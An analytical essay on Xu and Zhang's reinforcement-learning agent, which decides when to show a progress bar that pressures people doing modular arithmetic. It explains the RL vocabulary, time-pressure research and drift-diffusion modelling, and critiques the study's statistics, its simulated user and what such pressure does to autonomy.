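# How a reinforcement-learning agent decides when to put people under time pressure, and what this means for autonomy and manipulation

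## The experiment and the basic ideas of reinforcement learning

Time pressure is a cue or limit that makes a person feel they should answer sooner, such as a countdown, a ticking clock or a growing queue. Usually somebody fixes the cue in advance, but a computer that measures how quickly a person works can choose whether to apply pressure on each task. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices by trial and error, is one way to find the timing that changes the person's performance most. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Cognitive Exoskeleton*, built a small system of this kind for mental arithmetic and tested it on 79 people.

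### What a participant sees

Participants answer true-or-false questions one after another, such as 61 ≡ 26 (mod 4). Each question has two two-digit numbers and a one-digit divisor, and the statement is true if the difference between the two numbers is divisible by the divisor. Here the difference is 35, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so the correct answer is "False".

The questions people faced were probably a little easier than that one. *Modelling human logical reasoning process in dynamic environmental stress with cognitive agents* (Xu and Zhang, 2023) describes the earlier experiment that supplied its data, in which the last digit of the second number was always smaller than that of the first. People could therefore subtract the units without borrowing, as in 87 ≡ 45 (mod 6), where the difference is 42 and the answer is "True".

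On some trials (a trial is one question, from its appearance to the answer), a progress bar sits above the numbers. It grows by one unit a second, empties after five seconds and starts again. When it fills up, the question stays on the screen and the participant loses nothing. Xu and Zhang chose a bar over a clock because they wanted to create a sense of urgency without drawing attention to the exact time. Participants knew that the bar carried no penalty, but in interviews afterwards they reported trying to beat it.

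After two practice rounds of ten questions, each person completed two sessions of 100 questions. The bar never appeared in one session and could appear in the other. Half the participants did the session without the bar first, and the rest did it second. Whether the bar appeared on a given question was decided by a coin toss for one group and by the trained program for the other.

The participants also had a modest financial incentive to be quick. The instructions put accuracy first and speed second. Xu and Zhang ranked people by accuracy, used response time to break ties, and paid between $20 and $70 according to rank, minus a dollar for each wrong answer, with a minimum of $10. A slow answer could therefore lower someone's pay, but only through a tie. The bar added a feeling of urgency without changing how much a slow answer could cost.

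### The vocabulary, through one trial

In reinforcement learning, the *agent* is the program that makes the choices. Here it is the regulation agent, which decides before each question whether the person will see the bar.

The information the agent receives before choosing is its *observation*. The regulation agent observes eleven numbers, which are the person's average response time so far and their ten most recent response times. A response time is the number of seconds between a question appearing and the person answering it. The agent does not observe the question itself or whether the person answered correctly.

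The agent then takes an *action*, of which there are only two: show the bar or leave it off.

Once the person has answered, the program computes a *reward*. The word suggests a treat, but it is just a score, and training adjusts the agent so that the score grows as large as possible over time. On each trial the score is a baseline response time minus the time the person has just taken. Suppose the baseline is 5 seconds. An answer in 4.2 seconds then scores 0.8, and an answer in 6 seconds scores −1. (The agent can also collect a bonus at the end of the session.)

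Training changes the *policy*, the learned rule that turns an observation into an action. Here the policy is a neural network that takes the eleven numbers as input and outputs a probability of showing the bar. An *episode* is one run from the first question to the last, equivalent to one participant's whole time in the study. When it ends, the averages reset and another episode begins.

That leaves the problem of how to add up scores that arrive at different times. The standard answer is *discounting*. From any trial onward, the total that counts is

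r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where r₁ is the score on the present trial, r₂ the score on the next, and γ (gamma) a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a common setting, a second saved ten trials from now is worth about 0.90 of a second saved at once, and a second saved a hundred trials from now about 0.37. With γ at 0 the future counts for nothing.

The choice of γ can determine whether the agent shows a pressure cue. Suppose that showing the bar now would make a person half a second faster on this question, but would also tire them, making each of the next five answers 0.2 seconds slower. Over the six trials, the person loses half a second. With γ at 0.99, the discounted total is about −0.47, so the agent does better to leave the bar off. With γ below roughly 0.78, the total is positive and the agent does better to show it. The bar has the same effect on the person in both cases, and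 only the weight the designer has given to later trials differs.

Xu and Zhang trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO runs the current policy for a while, estimates whether each choice turned out better or worse than expected, and makes the better choices more likely and the worse ones less likely. It also limits how much each update can change those probabilities, because a large change based on little experience can ruin a policy that was working.

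"Better than expected" has an exact meaning here. A second network, the critic, estimates V(s), the discounted total still to come from a situation s. If an action earns reward r and leads to situation s′, its *advantage* is

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

which is positive when the action turned out better than the critic's estimate. PPO then adjusts the policy to maximize the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )

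where ρ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one, and the clip holds ρ within a margin ε of 1. Suppose ε is 0.2, the old policy showed the bar half the time in some situation, and showing it went well. The update gains by raising that probability as far as 60 percent and gains nothing by going further. The next round can start from there.

### Three ways to time a cue

The simplest option is a fixed schedule, which shows the bar on every trial, on every third trial, or after a coin toss. Nothing the person does affects the schedule. People may stop noticing a cue that is always there, and a badly timed cue may do harm that the schedule cannot detect.

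A hand-written rule closes the loop, meaning that the person's responses affect what the system does next. The rule might simply be "if the last few answers were slow, show the bar". Xu and Zhang's example from earlier work is AttentivU, a wearable device that measures brain activity and vibrates when the signal indicates that attention has dropped. They call strategies like this "myopic". Such a rule responds to the latest lapse, and nobody has worked out how responding to every lapse affects a person over an hour.

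In the 2023 experiment, Xu and Zhang wrote their own rule for when to show the bar. They kept the last 20 answers in a buffer and showed the bar only when five conditions were all met: average response time was above a threshold, the change in response time was above a threshold, accuracy was below a threshold, the bar had not yet appeared too often, and enough trials had passed since it last appeared. They compared this rule with no bar, a constant bar and a bar shown by coin toss. Response times fell most with the coin toss, by about 10.5 percent relative to the opening block of questions, compared with 5.4 percent with a constant bar, 3.4 percent under the rule and 1.2 percent with no bar. They attribute this to people getting used to a cue they can anticipate.

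This is weak evidence against hand-written rules in general. Each of the four groups had seven to ten people, and the only statistically significant pairwise difference was between random timing and no bar. It is also not quite clear what the rule did. In the 2023 paper, the bar appears when answers are slow and inaccurate. In a footnote to the later paper, Xu and Zhang describe the opposite rule, which turns the pressure off when performance drops and on when it holds up. Still, the result explains why they later used random timing as the baseline for their learned policy to beat.

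Unlike a rule, a policy trained on the total score over a session gets its timing from training. The designer specifies the score, and the training procedure finds when to apply time pressure to make the total large. In principle, that timing can include restraint, such as leaving the bar off after a slow answer because pressure at that point would lower later scores by more than it raises the current one. But whether the agent learns such restraint depends on who, or what, it practises on. If the person in training never slows down as a result of earlier pressure, the later loss in the invented case above does not exist, and the agent gains nothing by looking further ahead.

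### From recorded answers to real people

It did not practise on people. An untrained agent shows the bar more or less at random, and it needs a great many trials before its choices improve. The regulation agent took about 50,000 steps to settle, one step being one question. At 100 questions a session that is 500 sessions, and each time the researchers changed a training setting they would have had to recruit again. Xu and Zhang's way round this has three steps:

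1. *Fit a simulated user.* From more than 20,000 answers that people gave in the earlier experiment, they built a model that takes a question and the state of the progress bar and predicts how long a person would need to answer.
2. *Train the regulation agent on it.* The agent chooses, the simulated user "answers", and PPO adjusts the policy. This can go on for as long as the researchers like, and bad choices hurt nobody.
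3. *Apply the frozen agent to people.* Training stops, and the same policy then times the bar for every person in the agent's group, who in the event sped up by about 5 percent, against about 1 percent under the coin toss.

Because the agent is frozen, it still reacts to a person's response times but no longer learns from them. If the bar unsettles someone and slows their answers in a way the simulated user never showed, the agent will respond as it learned to in simulation, which may mean showing the bar more. Xu and Zhang acknowledge that transfer from simulation to reality is usually imperfect and that a few of their participants did not get faster. They suggest tuning the policy to each individual as a possible remedy.

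Xu and Zhang, who were both at the University of California San Diego, posted *Cognitive Exoskeleton* to the preprint server arXiv on 9 July 2025, but the work is older. On the page of their code repository, Xu and Zhang (2023) state that CHI 2023, the main conference on human-computer interaction, accepted the paper under the title *Augmenting Human Cognition with an AI-Mediated Intelligent Visual Feedback*. However, Zhang's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists nine conference papers from 2023, and none of them is at CHI. Such a list can easily be incomplete, and 2023 seems the right year for the study even if the paper was not at CHI. Xu and Zhang first described the simulated user in January 2023, and a later version, *CogReact* (2025), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

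The age of the work matters less than it would for a test of what AI can do. The policy is a small network with eleven inputs and an output of either on or off, and anyone who can record response times could train something similar today with free software. Xu and Zhang have released their code and data. They suggest uses beyond arithmetic, including teaching, regulating mental states, and a work timer that appears when a person's mind wanders and disappears when the person is anxious. They also think the trained agent might work on other tasks without changes, because its inputs reflect only how long people take, not the task itself.

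They call this augmentation, and that may well be the right word when someone wants to get through a set of sums faster. But the procedure would work the same way no matter who chose the score or whether the user wanted to be hurried. What does such an agent learn to do to people, and when is that acceptable?

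## Time pressure and what it does to speed, accuracy and anxiety

The progress bar in Xu and Zhang's experiments doesn't reduce the time people have to answer. If they answer faster when they see it, it must change how they feel about the time they have or where their attention goes. This kind of pressure usually makes people faster. Its effects on accuracy and state of mind are less consistent and depend a good deal on the type of pressure.

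### What counts as time pressure

Time pressure involves both an external cue or limit and the feeling that one should answer sooner. Researchers often define it by only one of these. In *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, time pressure is limited time to make a decision. *Evaluating the psychometric properties of the Chronic Time Pressure Inventory* treats it as the sense of having too little time for what one has to do.

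An urgent message can make people feel more time pressure even when a shorter time limit does not. Plonski, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *How much time to figure out how to get where?*, asked 226 people to plan and trace routes on unfamiliar maps, giving some 35 minutes for the whole task and others 25. Each map also came with a randomly chosen message, either "not urgent" or "urgent, hurry up!!!", and the urgent maps showed a red timer counting up. People reported much more time pressure on the urgent maps, but those with the 25-minute limit reported no more pressure than those with 35 minutes. The urgent message also raised stress ratings by 8.7 points on a 100-point scale and cut planning time by about 12 percent, without making the routes longer.

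Plonski and colleagues used the word "urgent" when they asked people afterwards how pressed they had felt on those trials, so part of the rating may just echo the label. The shorter planning time is harder to explain that way. Also, each person experienced only one of the two time limits, so those with 25 minutes had nothing to compare it with. Still, people hurried in response to a message that had no consequences, even though a real limit on the session did not make them feel hurried.

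When a real deadline passes, people lose something. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of clock timing on VDT visual search performance*, tested both a deadline and a plain clock on 21 students, who counted the letter E in grids filled mostly with Fs. In the first part, every session lasted four minutes and only the clock at the top of the screen varied. Students took 25.6 seconds per grid without a clock, 23.6 with a clock counting up and 22.8 with a countdown, and accuracy did not detectably change. In the second part, each grid had its own countdown, based on the student's earlier speed, and the grid vanished when time ran out. Under the tightest limit, students took 19.3 seconds per grid and got 67 percent of the grids right, compared with 83 percent under the loosest. They also reported more fatigue. Some of the lost accuracy is probably mechanical, because students could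 not finish counting once a grey screen had replaced the grid. A bar that fills up and starts again does not cause this kind of loss, because the task stays on the screen.

The same study shows how hard it is to give people neutral information about time. Students sped up when they saw a clock that counted up, even though it only showed how long they had been working. Hu and colleagues had asked them to imagine an emergency in which speed mattered, so they may have taken the clock as a reminder to hurry. Whether a clock informs people or pressures them seems to depend on what they think it is for.

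Paying people for speed gives them a reason to be quick whether or not they feel urgency, and it may work differently from a cue. *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy* reports that reward made people both faster and more accurate. Xu and Zhang's participants also had a weak incentive of this kind, but it was the same whether or not the bar was on the screen.

A threat attaches a bad consequence to doing poorly, such as letting down a partner or failing in front of a camera. Caviola, Carey and colleagues (2017), in *Stress, Time Pressure, Strategy Selection and Math Anxiety in Mathematics*, reviewed 19 papers on pressure in arithmetic. Eight of them used money, peer pressure or an audience, and seven of those eight used modular arithmetic, the same type of question that Xu and Zhang chose. None of the eight shortened the time, which limits what we can learn from them about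 the bar's effect.

### Less caution or faster thinking

Someone who answers faster when the bar appears may be settling for less evidence or gathering evidence more quickly. The drift-diffusion model, a standard model of choices between two options, has a separate parameter for each.

In the model, the evidence starts at zero, and over each short interval dt it changes by v·dt plus random noise with variance dt. The person gives the correct answer if the evidence reaches +a and the wrong one if it reaches −a. The drift v is the average rate at which evidence for the correct answer builds up. The boundary a is how much evidence the person needs before answering, so it measures caution. The response time is the decision time, which is how long the evidence takes to reach either boundary, plus a "non-decision time" for things like reading the question and pressing the button.

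Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give general formulas, which for this case reduce to

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av)

Both formulas have short derivations. Evidence at height x favours the correct answer by odds of e^(2vx) to 1, so a person who always stops at a distance a from the start is right with odds of e^(2av) to 1, which is the accuracy formula. The evidence climbs by v per unit of time on average, so the average height at which it stops equals v times the mean decision time. If p is the accuracy, that average height is ap − a(1−p), which equals a·tanh(av). Dividing by v gives the formula for mean decision time.

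Here are three cases, with time in the model's own units:

| | Drift v | Boundary a | Correct answers | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 1.5 | 95.3% | 1.36 |
| Less cautious | 1 | 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| Less cautious, thinking faster | 1.5 | 1 | 95.3% | 0.60 |

Lowering the boundary from 1.5 to 1 shortens the decision time by 44 percent but raises errors from 4.7 to 11.9 percent. If the drift then rises to 1.5, the decision gets faster still and accuracy returns to 95.3 percent, because accuracy depends only on the product of the boundary a and the drift v. Both decisions are faster than in the cautious case, and response times alone don't show that lowering the boundary without raising the drift more than doubles the errors. The regulation agent receives only response times, so it can't detect this increase.

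Telling people to hurry often has an effect close to that of making them less cautious. *Humans Optimize Decision-Making by Delaying Decision Onset* describes an experiment in which people asked to prioritize speed over accuracy cut their response times from 593 to 498 milliseconds, while their accuracy fell from 98 to 90 percent. *Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory* reports that the boundary, which represents how much evidence people need before responding, was 0.08 under speed instructions and 0.17 under accuracy instructions.

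In that same memory experiment, pressure lowered the boundary but also raised the estimated drift, from 0.05 to 0.08. Rafiei and Rahnev (2021), in *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*, tested more stringently whether pressure changes only the boundary. They had 20 people judge the tilt of a briefly flashed pattern 5,000 times each, under five different penalties for slowness. Under the harshest penalty, most people answered in under 300 milliseconds and did barely better than guessing. When Rafiei and Rahnev let every parameter in the model vary, the penalties shifted all of them, and the fit was still imperfect. *Support for the Time-Varying Drift Rate Model of Perceptual Discrimination* lists several other studies in which speed instructions changed the drift or the non-decision time. Why this happens is an open question. One proposal,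 which *“Reliable organisms from unreliable components” revisited* describes, is that the strength of the evidence changes during a single decision, and fitting a model with constant drift makes this look like an effect of the instructions.

People can also just move faster. In *Motor speed does not impact the drift rate*, stiff springs under the response buttons lengthened the non-decision time but did not change the drift rate. A progress bar that made people quicker with the mouse would shorten response times without changing how they did the sum.

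### Shortcuts and worry

All of this evidence comes from quick judgements about patterns and words. Mental arithmetic takes several steps over several seconds, and a person can save time by choosing different steps.

The long way to check whether 61 ≡ 26 (mod 4) is to subtract 26 from 61 and try to divide 35 by 4. A faster way is to notice that one number is odd and the other even, so their difference is odd and can't be divisible by 4. The answer is "False". A hurried person who switches to this shortcut saves time without losing accuracy, but one who guesses "True" for 84 ≡ 42 (mod 8) because all three numbers are even gets it wrong, since 8 does not divide 42.

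Time pressure can push people toward a better method or a worse one, and Caviola and colleagues found examples of both. In one experiment, 48 students had either 0.75 or 2.5 seconds to do simple additions. With the shorter deadline, they were more likely to try recalling the answers to larger sums instead of working them out, and for those sums recall was faster and more accurate. In another experiment, students with a 17-second limit more often applied proportional reasoning to word problems where it does not work. Caviola and colleagues think pressure more often leads people to a worse method, though they say the mechanism is unclear. People under pressure may choose badly, or they may not have time for the better method.

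A time limit can change how people solve problems even when they have time to spare. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* reports an experiment with Raven's matrices, puzzles in which a person picks the piece that completes a pattern. In the mild condition people had 20 minutes, which was enough for virtually everyone to finish without rushing, and the average person finished with half the time left. They were still less accurate and less confident than people without a limit. They also made less use of the slower method of working out what the missing piece should look like before choosing among the options. This experiment comes closer to Xu and Zhang's standard than most deadline studies, because the limit hardly constrained anyone.

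In an experiment in *Ubiquitous Working*, people under time pressure calculated faster but less accurately than people without it. The evidence is thin because both differences only just reached significance (p = 0.045 and 0.046), and time pressure had no detectable effect on the other measures of concentration and decision-making.

Time pressure tends to reduce accuracy more when good answers require looking things up. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, clinicians answered medical questions first from memory, with no time limit, and then with a search engine under low, medium or high time pressure. When searching, they answered 65 percent of questions correctly under low pressure but only 41 percent under high pressure, which was about ten points better than from memory.

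Pressure also causes errors by making people worry. Mental subtraction uses working memory, the small store in which a person holds numbers while working on them, and worrying about the result seems to use the same store. The studies of threats that Caviola and colleagues reviewed support this. Performance fell the most among people with the most working memory, because they normally relied on demanding step-by-step methods and pressure took away the capacity those methods needed. People with less working memory were already using simpler methods.

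A cue can also distract people. According to attentional control theory, which Caviola and colleagues describe, anxious people find it harder to ignore irrelevant things, whether on a screen or in their own heads. Urgency may have this effect even without anxiety. *Urgency forces stimulus-driven action by overcoming cognitive control* (Poth, 2021) starts from the finding that when people must respond urgently, they briefly cannot help looking at something that suddenly appears, even if their task is to look away from it. Xu and Zhang's bar keeps moving just above the numbers, so it both creates urgency and distracts people.

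The evidence on anxiety is contradictory. Caviola and colleagues found only three studies that manipulated time and measured anxiety about mathematics. Among 155 primary-school children, the anxious ones did worse under time pressure, and removing it helped the boys but not the girls. Among 36 gifted sixth-graders, the calmer children did worse with a time limit, while the anxious ones did equally well either way. Among 30 undergraduates, the limit hurt everyone's performance about equally. A later paper, *When approximate number acuity predicts math performance*, found that math anxiety predicted scores on a three-minute test of simple sums but not on two untimed tests. However, the untimed tests also had different and harder questions, so the time limit may not be the reason. Caviola and colleagues conclude that there is no good evidence that time pressure causes math anxiety. Plonski and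 colleagues' stress ratings are more informative about how unpleasant time pressure is in the moment.

### Is there a right amount of pressure?

Xu and Zhang argue that too little time pressure leaves people slow and too much makes them careless, so an algorithm that adapts to each person's performance could find a "sweet-spot" in between. Many psychologists would recognise this as the Yerkes–Dodson law. Textbooks usually draw it as an upside-down U, with performance rising as arousal (roughly, how keyed-up a person is) goes from low to moderate, and falling when arousal gets too high.

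In 1908, Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to choose between a light and a dark passage, giving them electric shocks of different strengths for mistakes. The mice learned fastest with strong shocks when the difference was easy to see, and with milder shocks when it was hard to see. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* blames the psychologist Donald Hebb for the simplified version of this finding, a single curve he drew in the 1950s that left out the difficulty of the task. *A review of music performance anxiety in the lens of stress models* also criticizes this omission, and adds that high arousal did not impair performance on the easy tasks.

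The single curve still has defenders. *A Multiple-Well Framework for Human Perceptual Decision-Making*, published in 2026, calls the inverted U a central regularity but grants that its exact form is disputed. The curve also has some direct support. *The Influence of Cortisol, Flow, and Anxiety on Performance in E-Sports* cites an experiment by Arent and Landers in which performance on a simple response-time task rose and then fell with physiological arousal. This result fits Hebb's curve but fits the 1908 pattern rather badly, because under that pattern performance on such a simple task should not have fallen.

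One problem with the curve relating arousal to performance is that it can fit almost any result. *A decrease in physiological arousal accompanied by stable behavioral performance* found that arousal fell during a session while performance stayed the same, and attributes this to participants being in the optimal part of the curve throughout. The curve could also have explained an improvement as the result of too much arousal at the start, or a decline as the result of too little at the end. Testing it requires measuring the same people on the same task at several levels of arousal.

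A bar that is either on or off gives at most two levels of pressure, which is too few to show whether performance peaks somewhere in between. There may be a best amount of pressure for a given person doing modular arithmetic, but Xu and Zhang assumed this and did not measure it. If the questions are easy enough for that person, more pressure might keep making them faster.

### Four schedules for one progress bar

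The 2023 experiment, whose data later went into the simulated user, examined timing more directly. Xu and Zhang recruited 50 people on their campus, with an average age of 21. They used six to try out the design and randomly assigned the other 44 to one of four schedules. On each of two days, participants answered 20 practice questions without the bar, then 300 questions under their group's schedule. Every 30 questions, they rated their attention and anxiety on a seven-point scale. Two people withdrew, three did not finish, and Xu and Zhang removed another three as extreme outliers, leaving 36.

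| When the bar appeared | People analysed | Change in response time | Published "SD" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | −1.2% | 2.1 points |
| Always | 9 | −5.4% | 2.2 points |
| On a random half of trials | 7 | −10.5% | 2.5 points |
| By a hand-written rule | 10 | −3.4% | 2.1 points |

Xu and Zhang report an overall difference between the groups (p = 0.044), but only one pair differed significantly, random against none (p = 0.039). Accuracy did not differ between groups (p = 0.97), and neither did average ratings of attention or anxiety. The day-to-day change in anxiety did differ between groups (p = 0.004), but Xu and Zhang do not follow up on this result.

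The data suggest that random pressure works best, but not as firmly as Xu and Zhang assumed when they used the random group's improvement as a target for the regulation agent.

The values in the table's last column, which are near 2 points, are very probably standard errors, which measure how precisely the study estimates each group's average, and not standard deviations, which measure how much individuals differ. If they were standard deviations, people in the same group would have changed by almost the same amount, and the F statistic, which compares differences between groups with differences inside them, would have been about 26. Xu and Zhang report 3.015. That figure implies a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, and dividing 6.5 by the square root of each group's size gives almost exactly the published numbers.

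With that correction, the gap between random and constant pressure looks much less impressive. It is 5.1 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 12 points in favour of random pressure to about 2 points in favour of constant pressure. The study gives reasonable evidence that people sped up more with a random bar than with no bar, but it does not show whether a random bar speeds people up more than one that is always there.

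A bigger problem is that Xu and Zhang compared each person's later answers with their own first block of 60 questions, so each percentage includes any gains from practice. Across all groups, people were 3.1 percent faster in the second block than in the first, and 7.2 percent faster by the fifth. Results from the group without the bar suggest that practice alone added little, but that group had only ten people.

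The schedules were already running during the first block, so the table does not show any effect that set in immediately. If a constant bar made people 10 percent faster from the first question and kept them there, the table would show no change. Xu and Zhang suggest that people got used to the constant bar. If so, they should have slowed down again after the first block, unless practice hid this, but they kept getting faster. The practice questions would have made a cleaner baseline, and Xu and Zhang write that these questions were partly meant to measure one.

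The random group also lost the most people. If the 44 participants were split evenly into groups of eleven, the analysis is missing four people from the random group, two from the constant group and one from each of the others. Xu and Zhang do not say which groups the outliers came from. If random pressure badly slowed someone who then left or was excluded as an outlier, the group's average would look better than it should.

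Even a larger study with this design could not explain any difference between the random and constant groups, because the random group saw the bar half as often and also could not predict it, and either might matter. A fifth group that saw the bar on every second question would have had the same amount of pressure as the random group, but in a predictable order.

Finally, the unchanged accuracy is only weak evidence that people stayed as cautious. If the cautious person from the drift-diffusion table, who gets 95.3 percent correct, becomes 10.5 percent faster purely by lowering the boundary, their accuracy falls only to 94.0 percent. Mental arithmetic may not follow the model closely, but people probably differ from one another in accuracy by more than those 1.3 percentage points. With seven to ten people in each group, Xu and Zhang could easily have missed a drop in caution large enough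 to account for all of the extra speed.

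## The simulated user that replaces people in training

The 2023 experiment was too small to show which schedule works best, but Xu and Zhang used its 21,157 answers to fit a simulated user, and later trained the regulation agent entirely on that model. If the model mispredicts how people react to the bar, the agent's policy will reflect the same error.

### Other ways to train the agent

Without a simulated user, people would have had to do almost 70 hours of mental arithmetic to train each version of the agent, at five seconds for each of the 50,000 questions.

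A simpler program can learn from far fewer answers. It keeps a running estimate of how well each action works, usually picks the better one, and occasionally tries the other. Xu and Zhang cite a simplified learner by Liao and colleagues that sends physical activity suggestions to people's phones and adjusts them as it records data such as step counts.

Such a program could probably find out whether the bar helps at all. Suppose a person's response times vary by about 30 percent from question to question and the bar makes them 5 percent faster. The program then needs roughly 290 answers with the bar and 290 without it for the effect to be twice its standard error. At 100 questions per session, six people's sessions would be enough. Learning when to show the bar is much harder, because the bar can have been on or off in 1,024 different patterns over the last ten questions alone.

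Another option is to learn from records of earlier sessions. The coin-toss group is the most useful, since any pattern could have come up. To evaluate a new schedule, a researcher looks for stretches where the coin tosses matched it. The seven people in that group answered about 4,200 questions. Half of those answers are usable if the new rule concerns one question at a time, but only about four stretches will match if it specifies ten questions in a row. Some methods get more out of the data by pooling similar stretches, but they have to assume something about how people behave, which is already a step towards a simulated user.

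Learning from records can work well when the decision depends less on long sequences. Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, describes a program that decides how much help an AI adviser should give a person at each moment. A team led by Zana Buçinca trained it on records of people working with such an adviser. In experiments with more than 1,000 participants, it improved the joint performance of person and AI more than the other kinds of support the team tried.

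Training an agent on simulated users first is an older idea than Xu and Zhang's system. In 2021, *Using Cognitive Models To Train Warm Start Reinforcement Learning Agents* proposed it to address the "cold start" problem, in which an agent with no experience serves its first users badly. An agent given a "warm start" can keep learning from real people, whereas Xu and Zhang's agent was frozen and could not correct what the simulation got wrong.

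### From a sum to a response time

To produce an answer to 61 ≡ 26 (mod 4), the simulator first runs a neural network that reads the question one character at a time and outputs the remainder, 3. Xu and Zhang trained the network to solve the questions, not to imitate people. They used 80 percent of the 20,414 possible questions for training, and the network solved 99.93 percent of the rest. They wanted the 256 numbers it computes just before its answer, which they hoped would reflect what makes one question harder than another.

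Those 256 numbers and the question's position in the session go into two support-vector models, a standard tool for making predictions from examples. One predicts whether a person will choose "True" or "False", and the other predicts how many seconds they will take to answer without time pressure. Both made better predictions from the network's numbers than from the raw digits of the question.

The first model matched people's choices 96 percent of the time, but a high match rate is easy to reach on this task. Under the published rules for generating questions, about five statements in six are false, so a model that always answered "False" would match most choices. A model that did the sums correctly would match people whenever they were right. The second model predicted response times less accurately, with an average error of 36.5 percent.

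The simulator then turns the predicted time into a path for the evidence, which starts at 0.5, halfway between the two answers, and climbs until it reaches a boundary. The boundary is the first model's confidence in its choice, say 0.96. Xu and Zhang call this a drift-diffusion model, but it lacks the random noise that normally defines one. The evidence follows a smooth S-shaped curve, on the grounds that people doing a sum grow steadily more confident. The boundary also differs from the one in the standard model, which measures how cautious a person is.

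Finally, a second reinforcement-learning agent adds the effect of pressure. (It is separate from the regulation agent, and its only job is to make the simulation realistic.) It works in steps of a fifth of a second. At each step it receives the question and a picture of the bar at that moment, and outputs an action *a* between −1 and 1. A positive action speeds the evidence up, a negative one slows it down, and zero leaves it alone. The change at each step is

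λ · a · (R − 0.5) / (5T)

where R is the boundary, T is the predicted time in seconds, and λ is a factor that keeps the changes small. The fraction is just the average climb per step without pressure.

Suppose the predicted time is 5.2 seconds, or 26 steps. If the evidence rose in a straight line with a constant λ·a of 0.18, it would reach the boundary in about 22 steps, and the simulated user would answer after 4.4 seconds.

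The boundary R does not affect this result. The normal climb and the added push are both proportional to the distance between 0.5 and R, so the distance cancels out. The same is true of any curve that the simulator stretches to fit between the two points. A simulated user with a boundary of 0.96 speeds up exactly as much as one with a boundary of 0.60. In effect, the model rescales a predicted time and leaves out how much evidence a person wants before answering.

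Xu and Zhang compared this agent, which works in small steps, with one that took in the whole five-second animation at once and output a single change in response time. On the same graphics card, the stepwise agent trained in 4.4 minutes and the other in 38.3. The stepwise agent's predictions were also closer to people's actual response times in most comparisons.

### How the simulation earns its score

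The agent inside the simulator receives a reward only when the simulated answer arrives. If E₀ is the error of the original prediction and E₁ the error after the agent's changes, both as fractions of the real response time, the reward is

(E₀ − E₁) / E₀ if E₁ is smaller than E₀, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a person took 4.0 seconds, the original prediction was 5.2 seconds and the new one is 4.4. The relative errors are 0.30 and 0.10, so the reward is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67. A perfect prediction earns 1. A penalty of 1 also applies if the evidence has not reached the boundary after ten seconds.

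This formula doesn't penalise an agent for making a prediction worse. An agent that cuts every error by a tenth gets a reward of 0.1 each time. An agent that removes the error on half the questions and doubles it on the other half gets 0.5 on average, although its average error is unchanged. The second agent gets the higher reward even though the first is the better simulator. The trained agent did reduce the average error, so it can't have behaved as badly as the second agent, but a reward that subtracted points for worse predictions would have been safer.

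### A 30 percent error and a 5 percent effect

Xu and Zhang fitted the general version of the simulated user to everyone's data and used it to train the regulation agent. This simulated user has a mean error of 30 percent, so it is typically off by a second and a half on an answer that took five seconds. The regulation agent later made people about 5 percent faster, which is a quarter of a second on a five-second answer.

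This mismatch is less damaging than it looks, because the regulation agent needs the simulator only for the average difference between answering with the bar and answering without it. People's times vary for many reasons that no model could predict, but the resulting errors mostly average out over thousands of questions.

The 30 percent figure is almost no help in judging whether that difference is right. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with an average size of 30 percent, and the bar really makes people 5 percent faster. A model that ignored the bar would then have an average error of 30.3 percent on questions with the bar. That increase would be too small to notice, but a regulation agent trained on the model could not learn from it when to show the bar.

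The second stage of the simulator reduced the error by more than that, from 36.5 to 30 percent, but much of the improvement may be unrelated to pressure. Xu and Zhang plot a "time pressure effect" for all four groups, including the one that never saw the bar. In that group, the agent can only have been correcting other mistakes in the original predictions.

Percentage errors also reward guessing low. If someone takes three seconds half the time and six seconds the other half, always guessing 4.5 gives an average error of 37.5 percent, while always guessing three gives 25 percent. An agent could therefore improve its score by shortening every prediction, with or without the bar.

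More seriously, the general model has no input that identifies who is answering. In the data, one group of ten people never saw the bar and another group of nine always did. If the second group happened to contain faster people, their speed would appear in the model as an effect of the bar. Random assignment prevents this on average, but these groups are small. If people's typical speeds vary with a standard deviation of 25 percent, two groups of this size will differ by roughly 11 percent by chance, which is twice the effect the regulation agent later achieved.

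The hand-written rule introduced a different bias in its group, because it chose when to show the bar based on how people had been performing. Only the coin-toss group allows an unbiased comparison of the same people with and without the bar, and it contributed about a fifth of the answers.

Xu and Zhang tested the simulator on people whose data they had left out, and it followed the ups and downs of their response times better than the version without small steps. This is useful evidence about the trend over a session, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the bar. A proper check of that effect would fit the simulator without some of the coin-toss participants, predict how much the bar speeds them up, and compare the prediction with what happened.

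Comparing the trained regulation agent's results on simulated and real users gives another indirect check on the simulator. When Xu and Zhang ran the agent on the simulated user, it reached their target of a 10.5 percent reduction in response time. With real people, it managed about half that. Some loss was to be expected, and the two figures use different baselines, since the real participants each had a full session without the bar to compare against. The gap is therefore at best a rough guide to the simulator's quality.

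### Pressure that never causes a mistake

The model that produces the simulated user's answer, "True" or "False", does not receive the bar as an input, so pressure can change when the simulated user answers but not which answer it gives.

Xu and Zhang defend this assumption by saying that they told participants to put accuracy first, so pressure should not affect it much. Their earlier experiment was too small to confirm this. The assumption might be roughly right for careful students who are paid for accuracy, but it would be a bad one for people who care mostly about finishing.

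Adding accuracy to the regulation agent's reward would achieve nothing with this simulator, because the simulated answer is equally likely to be right whether the bar is on or off. The simulated user would first have to be changed, for instance by using a real drift-diffusion model in which the bar lowers the boundary, so that some of the extra speed comes with extra errors. Fitting that model would require data from people who make more mistakes under pressure.

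The simulator also does not predict the anxiety ratings from the 2023 experiment, so a schedule that made people very anxious would look the same in training as one that barely bothered them.

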